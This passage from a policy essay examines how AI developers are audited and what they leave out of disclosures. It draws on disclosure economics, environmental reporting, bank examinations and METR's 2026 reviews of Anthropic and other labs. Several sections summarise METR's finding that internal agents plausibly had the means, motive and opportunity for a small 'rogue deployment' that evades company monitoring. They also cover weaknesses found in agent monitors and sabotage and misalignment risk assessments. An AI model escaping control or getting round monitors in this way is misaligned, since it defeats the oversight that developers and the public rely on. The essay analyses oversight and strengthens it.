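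Anthropic may have gone further than the law requires by giving outsiders some say in who reviews it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove some of Anthropic's board members. Signal and Syntax (2026), a news site, reported that an April 2026 update to Anthropic's safety policy lets the Trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

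That would take some of the choice away from management, although a power to request a review is weaker than a power to order one. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and "disinterested". But the policy is voluntary and Anthropic can change it quickly, having issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, so it offers weaker protection than a law would.

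### Would an assigned auditor know enough?

ARI's plan for federal regulation would eventually have the government assign one of a developer's two auditors. One objection is that AI companies are harder to audit than textile plants. A Gujarat auditor needed a day on site and standard equipment, while an AI auditor has to learn how one company trains, tests and releases its models. An assigned auditor might not be able to do this, or the staff might not trust them.

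Random assignment can be limited to qualified auditors. The Gujarat researchers drew only on firms that the regulator had already certified, and they gave each firm work in proportion to its capacity. California's planned registry of AI auditors could eventually supply a similar list. If only one firm on the list understood biological weapons, the assignment couldn't be random, but the developer still couldn't avoid that firm.

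Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a company takes a lot of time or money. The supply-chain study suggests that familiarity makes auditors slightly less critical, but a 4% drop in recorded violations seems minor compared with what a newcomer to an AI company could miss. A non-renewable term of several years would let an auditor learn about the company without having to please it to be reappointed.

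The worry about trust is harder to answer. Staff may speak more freely to an auditor their company chose, and a legal right to documents doesn't make them candid. In Illinois, an unwelcome auditor with no explicit right to interviews could receive many documents but little help understanding them. A developer may also have good reasons to refuse a particular auditor, such as the auditor's ties to a rival or poor security. A regulator could let the developer reject candidates for stated reasons without letting it choose the auditor.

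Back-checks could start before the state begins assigning auditors, though they would probably do less good without assignment. In an AI audit, a second team could compare a launch date with the approval date, or rerun a dangerous-capability test if the developer had saved the exact model version and settings. But no instrument measures whether a head of safety has real authority, so two honest teams could interview the same people and disagree, as ESG raters often do about governance. A regulator who punished auditors for such disagreements would encourage them to avoid the question.

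## What companies leave out when they must report

Even an honest auditor's report reaches the public only after the developer has redacted it. According to a well-known argument in economics, the redactions should hardly matter, because sensible readers will assume that whatever a company hides is bad news.

### Why silence should give bad news away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five AI developers have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where higher is safer. Each can publish its score or withhold it, but can't lie. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which.

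1. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 will look better if they publish, so they do.
2. Readers can now work out that the three silent developers average 40. The developer with 60 publishes.
3. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and everyone knows its score anyway.

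Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a developer that blacked out a test result would in effect admit that the result was bad.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process breaks down when readers can't tell whether a company has anything to publish. Add five more developers that never ran the test, and suppose they would have averaged 60 too. The developers with 60, 80 and 100 still publish, which leaves seven silent ones with an average of:

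(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7 ≈ 51

The developer with 40 now looks better if it keeps quiet, so the unravelling stops there. The developer with 20 gets credit for 51.

A credible claim of confidentiality has the same effect. Suppose all ten developers ran the test, but five can't publish their results because the details would help someone build a weapon. If those five average 60, the calculation is the same, and readers can't distinguish the two developers withholding bad scores from the five with a real reason for secrecy. The excuse is most believable for tests of dangerous abilities, and METR's published reviews of AI companies already contain redactions.

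Publishing can itself also harm a company, for instance by helping a competitor, as Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. If publishing lowered each of the original five developers' results by the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 40 would end up with 25. It would do better to stay silent alongside the developer with 20, since readers would then give both of them 30.

Illinois developers must describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers will often know that a result exists. That helps with Dye's problem but not with confidentiality. The requirement could also discourage a developer from running a test it expects to fail, unless its safety framework commits it to doing so.

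### Publishing the harmless part

A company can also publish a great deal and leave out what matters most. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied what discourages this among 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage, to calculate a score:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental harm disclosed

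In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad company that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the harm it does, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means a company looks more open than it is.

The average score was −0.10, so the typical company was not hiding its worst pollution. But scores ranged from −0.94 to 0.63, and some companies evidently were. The score measures only how slanted a company's reporting is, so a company that publishes nothing gets 0, the same as one that publishes everything.

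Companies that did more environmental damage reported less selectively. One standard deviation more damage was associated with a score about 0.10 lower, a little under half the standard deviation of the scores. Marquis and Toffel think this is because activists and journalists watch heavy polluters closely, so those companies are more likely to get caught. The pattern was slightly stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties, which fits that explanation. However, neither feature was associated with less selective reporting among companies in general.

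This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, since the leading developers get plenty of attention. But a railroad's critics can look up which pollutants railroads usually produce and notice when its report omits one. Nobody has a comparable list of a new AI model's dangers, with an estimate of the harm from each. Even Trucost's estimates were based on companies' revenues in each industry and typical pollution rates, not on measurements at their sites.

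### Reported cuts and rising emissions

From the mid-1990s, American companies could report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary government register. The Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describe the original rules as "intentionally flexible". Companies could choose which gases to report and could report a single project instead of their total emissions. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 companies and other organisations had taken part.

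Electric utilities also had to file detailed records of their fuel use with a federal regulator, so researchers could calculate their actual emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared those emissions with what the utilities reported to the register. As a group, the participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out of the register cut their emissions. Taking part had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

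The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 550 reports over eight years. In 323 of them, or 59%, the company's actual emissions had gone up. Lyon said the companies were taking advantage of loose rules, not lying.

Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 10 million tons to 11 million. It could truthfully report that upgrading one plant saved 200,000 tons. The rules also allowed comparison with a hypothetical baseline, so the utility could estimate that it would have emitted 12 million tons without its efforts and report a cut of 1 million.

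The register probably didn't cause the increase. Participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand for electricity, so their emissions might have risen anyway. But a reader looking for utilities that were cutting emissions would have done better to pick from those outside the register than from those in it.

An AI developer could do the same in a risk report by comparing its new model with an imaginary version without safeguards. It could then report a large reduction in risk even if the new model is more dangerous than the one it replaces. An Illinois auditor might still confirm every figure in that comparison.

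The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures. Kim and Lyon thought only mandatory reporting with consistent standards would solve the problem.

### What happened under a mandate

The United States introduced mandatory reporting soon afterwards. From 2010, any site emitting more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year had to report its emissions for publication. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied the rule's effect by comparing changes at power plants it covered with changes at exempt ones. The sample ran from 2004 to 2018, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

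Covered plants cut their emission rates by 7%, and those owned by publicly traded companies by 10%. Plants of all sizes had already been reporting their emissions, but the new programme made the figures much easier to find and compare. So publication by itself seems to have led companies to cut their emission rates, perhaps because shareholders were paying attention to the figures.

In the later published version, though, Yang and colleagues found no company-wide reduction. Companies that owned both covered and exempt plants had moved emissions to the exempt ones, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56% in the 2021 estimates. The 7% figure may therefore be too high, because the rule raised emission rates at some of the plants in the comparison group.

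The mandate produced standardised figures that could each be accurate while together giving a misleading picture. Any reporting threshold makes this possible. An Illinois developer, for example, might do some of its riskier work on models below the computing threshold, since testing a smaller model does not risk bad publicity if it never has to report the results.

Companies also keep discretion under a broader mandate. The EU's sustainability reporting directive requires large companies to assess which topics are material, both for their finances and for people and the environment. Nahrstedt (2026), in *Double Materiality in Practice*, notes that researchers have had little evidence on how companies make those decisions.

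The directive got companies to publish more than vague good intentions. According to Frank Bold's *Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures*, a review of the first reports by 100 large European companies found that the rules had produced useful data. Of those companies, 73% reported targets for cutting emissions and 54% outlined a transition plan. Readers can later check whether a company met a dated target, though the target itself only states what the company intends to do.

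### What formal reports say about AI

Many companies already discuss AI in their annual financial and sustainability reports. In November 2025, the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed such reports from 50 companies in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025). Half were technology companies, including AI developers and chip makers, and half were in other industries such as banking, healthcare and retail. The researchers read more than 200 reports and policies and recorded whether each company mentioned a topic at all, counting borderline cases as mentions.

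| Topic | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cybersecurity breaches, data loss or systems failure | 92% | 68% |
| Risk of breaking laws or regulations | 88% | 80% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 88% | 40% |
| Effects on fairness and bias | 80% | 48% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 44% | 16% |
| Effects on jobs | 44% | 20% |
| Effects on national or global security | 12% | 0% |

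Only three of the 25 technology companies mentioned effects on national or global security, the topic in the table closest to the catastrophic risks in the Illinois Act. The companies wrote much more often about legal trouble and data breaches, which could cost their investors money. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that the companies do this because they worry about the consequences of leaving those topics out.

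In their reports, companies often listed a risk such as bias without saying how likely or severe it was, or whether it was getting worse. Some of the text looked like boilerplate. A warning that AI "may" produce biased results applies to nearly every company that uses AI, so it doesn't help readers tell careful companies from careless ones. The reports contained almost no figures on AI's effects on people and society. Some referred to the separate documents in which developers publish test results for particular models, but didn't include the results themselves.

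Some of these gaps are reasonable. A retailer may have nothing useful to say about national security, and Allison-Hope and colleagues stress that companies shouldn't cover every topic. They kept the companies anonymous, so readers can't check how the frontier developers compare with the rest. The Illinois rules should improve coverage because they require developers to address catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of new models, but they don't guarantee that the summaries will contain comparable figures.

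### How to score missing information

Anyone who assesses these companies has to decide what to do when one doesn't provide an answer. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in a post on the forum LessWrong that an assessor can give a bad score to a developer that withholds too much, or make a best guess.

In the ten-developer example, five have a real reason for secrecy. If the assessor gives every silent developer the lowest score, 20, then the developer with 40 will publish and the one with 20 gains nothing by hiding. But the five with real secrets truly average 60, so their scores will be 40 points too low on average. Giving each silent developer a best guess of 51 would be right on average, but it would let the developers with 20 and 40 stay hidden.

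Unfair scores can also damage the assessor's credibility. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind said this made the project seem less credible or usable to them. A developer can exploit such a mistake by telling its staff that the assessor doesn't know what is going on, and staff who can see the real security measures may well agree. Shlegeris thinks it would be hard to get people to accept assessments that assume the worst, but plausibly worth trying.

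Best guesses can also mislead, because people often assume that a silent company resembles similar ones that have published. In the example, the three developers that publish average 80. If the assessor gave that score to everyone else, the developer with 60 would stop publishing, and the average of the remaining two would rise to 90. The developer with 80 would then stop too, leaving only the developer with 100, and all ten would score 100.

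Crippa, Berg and Rigobon (2026), in *Corporate Omissions*, tried to correct this kind of error in data on about 8,300 American public companies a year from 2012 to 2023. Only 4% disclosed their direct emissions in 2012, and 17% did in 2023. Researchers usually fill the gaps with estimates based on companies of similar size in the same sector. When Crippa and colleagues instead allowed for heavy emitters being less willing to disclose, estimated average emissions were 15% to 19% higher.

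Nobody can test that assumption directly, because the figures are missing. But some companies later began disclosing their emissions, and for the heaviest emitters among them, the corrected estimates were less likely to be too low. There are too few frontier AI companies for a statistical correction like this, so an assessor would have to judge how suspicious each omission is.

An auditor with access to a company's secret results can sometimes read them instead of guessing, then publish only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and in Illinois the company picks the auditor.

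An auditor can't assess material that the developer refuses to hand over. Financial auditors who lack enough evidence can decline to give an opinion and explain why. The Illinois Act requires the report to state whether the developer "substantially complied", but it is unclear whether an auditor could say they couldn't tell.

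## What outside reviewers with access to AI companies have found

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic from August to October 2026. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR finished the rest of the review and told readers that this check was missing, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

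METR's reviews are the closest thing so far to a trial of the Illinois audit, but METR assesses how dangerous a company's models are, which the Illinois Act doesn't require an auditor to do. Companies also take part in METR's reviews by choice, and a company that invites reviewers in will probably help them more than one that has to admit them. An Illinois auditor might therefore find less at a reluctant company.

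### Four companies, one shared verdict

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mainly examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission.

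Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote one public report.

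METR grouped the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

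Outsiders without access couldn't have reached that conclusion, because they can't test a company's internal models or see how its staff use them. But the conclusion covers the four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers can't tell whether Meta runs a bigger risk than Google.

METR also wrote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have left before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told anyone. If six companies had started and the two with the most alarming results had left, readers would have seen the same four names. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't treat a company's silence as bad news if they don't know the company was ever involved.

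The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected such decisions, which is more troubling than dropping a claim because it didn't hold up, as any careful auditor would. An Illinois auditor who hopes to be rehired has the same reason to be tactful, also has a fee at stake, and may not disclose this to readers.

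The terms were still better than earlier ones. Some previous agreements required METR to submit its reports for a company's approval. This time the companies got a courtesy draft a week before publication and had no right to approve it.

METR's *Updates* reports that METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Publishing full details of such weaknesses could help someone exploit them, so this kind of review may benefit the company much more than it benefits readers.

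### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic writes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed parts of them since October 2025. These reviews are closer to an audit than the four-company exercise is, because METR starts from Anthropic's claims and checks whether the evidence supports them.

The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, but disagreed on one point and recommended improvements. It also warned that its methods would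 not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic again shared an unredacted report when METR reviewed the sabotage risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR (2026) drew on its own tests of the model as well as Anthropic's evidence. Because it expected Anthropic to change the public report, METR published two versions of its review and explained how they differed.

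The sharpest disagreement came in May, over Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't establish it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

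METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests seem much stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

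METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but the details of its review show that Anthropic's own report couldn't support that conclusion. This gives readers a good reason to read the next report more sceptically, which they wouldn't have had if METR had published only its verdict.

Anthropic planned corrections, so METR wrote an updated review that anticipated them. But METR also published the original review and recommended reading that one. This matters for Illinois, where an auditor could show a developer a draft, let the developer fix the problems, and then deliver a milder report. The developer has to publish the report it receives, but readers might never learn about the draft.

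According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. So an outsider can check a company's reasoning while no one checks its decisions about what to publish.

Outside reviews can vary greatly in depth, as one from October 2026 shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They called their review relatively lightweight, but a reader who saw only that METR had "reviewed" the report might have imagined something much more thorough. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing,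 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR got far more access for its next assessment. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

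They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. This matters for catastrophic risk because a company whose AI builds better AI could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready or anyone outside the company is prepared.

On November 5, 2026, METR reported that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though not everyone on the METR team agreed. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

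| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

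METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the interview evidence as mixed. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had made them quicker to implement, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though researchers who code that much faster still have to wait for training runs to finish. METR gave those polls little weight.

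Access to internal models changed the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, argues that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He writes that this explanation no longer works when the internal models are included, and that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

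Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. When reviewers publish a result they didn't expect, their findings probably depend on the facts, which makes the report informative. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, so some readers learned much more from the assessment than others.

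### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to say that its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

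The published benchmark analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, which could mean almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR's judgement of "about twice" draws partly on the hidden evidence, so readers who don't trust METR's reading of that evidence have only the wide range to go on.

Bottlenecks matter even more for whether the acceleration continues. It might stall if, for example, experiments soon have to wait for scarce computing power. The public can't see the details that would help to predict whether this will happen.

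Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is worth taking seriously, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would make the danger worse. But a company could also claim confidentiality to hide alarming evidence.

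Someone could read the full version without it being made public. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena it from Anthropic. Illinois could have provided for similar access, but the audit clause gives the state only the redacted copy.

Three METR projects from 2026 show how the terms varied.

| | Four-company report | October misalignment review | November acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
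| What METR examined | Internal models and non-public information | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves |
| Could a company stop publication? | It could withdraw early, but couldn't veto the final report | Yes | METR controlled its own conclusions |
| What could a company redact? | Non-public information about itself | Anything | Any non-public information |
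| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it considered highly relevant | There were none | They covered most of the evidence it found most informative |

The project with the most access also had the most damaging redactions. A company that shows a reviewer only what it is nearly ready to publish will have little to remove from the review. A fully published review may therefore be less valuable than a heavily redacted one.

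### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a second document comparing Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, Brinsa writes. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

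METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence described the speed-up as below two, which was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have pictured 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

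It is tempting to set METR's headline figure of two against Anthropic's "not yet", but they measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would go without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it. If progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without that extra help it would have risen only to 1.2:

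2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

That is still below two, so METR's headline doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's public statement. The true figure could be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. Anthropic's private wording, which no outside rater could have seen, is better evidence that the public statement played down the acceleration.

An Illinois auditor could make the same comparison, since the Act provides access to unredacted versions of what a developer publishes. But the auditor might not object to the result, because the Act exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, and Anthropic could point to a central estimate below two. METR could criticise the sentence as unhelpful without deciding whether it broke a rule.

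Anthropic could also have redacted the private wording, which METR was the first to publish. The company let METR publish it even though it was mildly embarrassing, which is some evidence that Anthropic used its redaction rights mainly for the purpose it gave.

### What Anthropic disclosed without a reviewer

Anthropic's 186-page report, published on August 14, also contained bad news that no outside reviewer had found. It revealed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

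The most serious disclosure concerned the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk, though not above "low", ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

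The gap was still open when Anthropic assessed its risks in February. METR's published reviews from those months dealt with sabotage and automated research, so this failure was outside their scope. The fact that an outside expert had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports was therefore no reason for readers to feel reassured about it.

A compliance audit might have done better here. If a company's safety framework promises that filters will run on its models, leaving them off millions of chats for 11 months is a material deviation that an Illinois auditor would have to describe. But an auditor who sampled only the filters' records would miss the gap, just as one who sampled an injury log would miss the injuries that managers left out. To catch it, the auditor would have to start with a list of everyone using the models.

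Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this report. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. He viewed the report moderately positively, provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst mistakes. Readers can't tell that from a voluntary disclosure, since a company could admit one failure and conceal another. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

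Companies and outside reviewers may be suited to finding different problems. A company has the records and staff to discover that a filter isn't running. It is probably worse at noticing that its own carefully worded sentence gives the wrong impression, which an outsider who has read the private version can spot quickly.

### Trusting the reviewer's judgement

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust reviewers not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions rather than rely on the reviewers' judgement.

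Her argument starts with how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A confident verdict from a reviewer would therefore hide a lot of guesswork. Published evidence lets other companies copy what works and lets scientists with no stake in the industry disagree. It also helps people spot a reviewer who is incompetent or too friendly with the company.

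METR acknowledges that the November assessment falls well short of that standard. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same access might have come up with 1.5. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic supplied a fair selection of data, since it could decline individual requests.

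Cotra's better example is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR didn't publish everything about its methods, but she thinks a careful reader would interpret the report about as well as she does. A past incident may be easier to describe openly than a company's research methods, which its rivals would like to copy.

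Readers also have to take a reviewer's independence partly on trust. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers know about both problems only because METR chose to disclose them, though the Illinois Act would at least require an auditor to disclose conflicts of interest.

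In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This access should help METR ask better questions, but it won't help readers check the answers if Anthropic still redacts most of the important evidence.

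Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If it let one of them study the same internal data as METR without first seeing METR's answer, the public would have an independent check on METR's estimate. Two estimates close to 2 would be fairly convincing even with the evidence redacted, while estimates of 1.2 and 2.8 would give readers reason not to rely much on either.

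## Reports in other industries, tested against later failures

METR's reviews of AI companies are too recent to compare with later outcomes. Inspectors and testers have scored banks, carmakers, nursing homes and restaurants for much longer, and researchers have compared many of those scores with later failures, injuries and deaths. The results vary across the seven cases below. Some of the studies tested whether a report predicted harm, and others tested whether publishing it changed anyone's behaviour.

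### Bank examiners and the age of a rating

American bank examiners work for the government, visit banks and see confidential information, much as ARI's proposed AI examiners would. In the 1980s they rated each bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (CAMEL). The overall rating runs from 1 (basically sound) to 5 (extremely likely to fail soon).

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, took the ratings that 9,880 banks held at the end of 1987 and checked them against the 244 failures among those banks between April 1988 and March 1990. For comparison, they built a statistical model from seven figures in each bank's public accounts, such as its equity, overdue loans and income. They estimated the model on earlier failures, not the ones it was supposed to predict.

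They then ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failures were in the worst tenth.

| Banks included, by age of rating | Failures in the worst tenth by examiners' rating | Failures in the worst tenth by public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters old | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters old | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters old | 73% | 86% |
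| All banks | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 59% | 95% |

About 2.5% of all the banks failed. The failure rate was about 18% (181 of 988 banks) in the tenth that examiners rated worst, and 0.7% among the rest. A tenth picked at random would have failed at about the overall rate, so even the old ratings contained a lot of information.

But examiners' ratings predicted failures only slightly better than the public accounts did when the ratings were fresh, and worse once the sample included ratings three quarters old. An Illinois audit report will be up to a year old before the next one arrives, or older if the auditor takes months to write it.

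The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners. When they visit a bank that has been slow to admit its losses, they make it record them, and the corrected figures go into the public accounts. The statistical model therefore relied partly on the examiners' work. Examiners also designed the ratings to summarise a bank's condition, not to forecast failure.

A newer study, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), used confidential ratings from 2000 to 2023, a period with about 550 bank failures. In the last year before failure, 70% of the banks had the worst rating and only 7% had a 1 or a 2. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in having a 2 when it collapsed in March 2023.

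The study measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bank that failed had a worse score than a randomly chosen bank that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The figures below come from tests on data that the researchers had not used to fit the models.

| When the bank failed | Examiners' ratings | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 0.96 | 0.94 |
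| Two to three years later | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Four to five years later | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Outdated ratings don't seem to explain the weaker results at longer horizons, because the pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at examination dates. The examiners seem to have been better at recognising damage than what would cause it. Banks that had been expanding their lending much faster than others were more likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse. Correia and his co-authors suggest that examiners may have neglected the risk or found it hard to restrain a bank that still looked healthy. An examiner at a fast-growing AI company could face the same difficulty.

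Even the one-year result is partly circular. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, so a rating of 5 can reflect a decision they are already close to making. Failure also depended on how strict the supervisor was. Some banks alternated between federal and state examiners, and those that happened to get the stricter federal ones early in the 2008 crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where the average failure rate was 3.4%.

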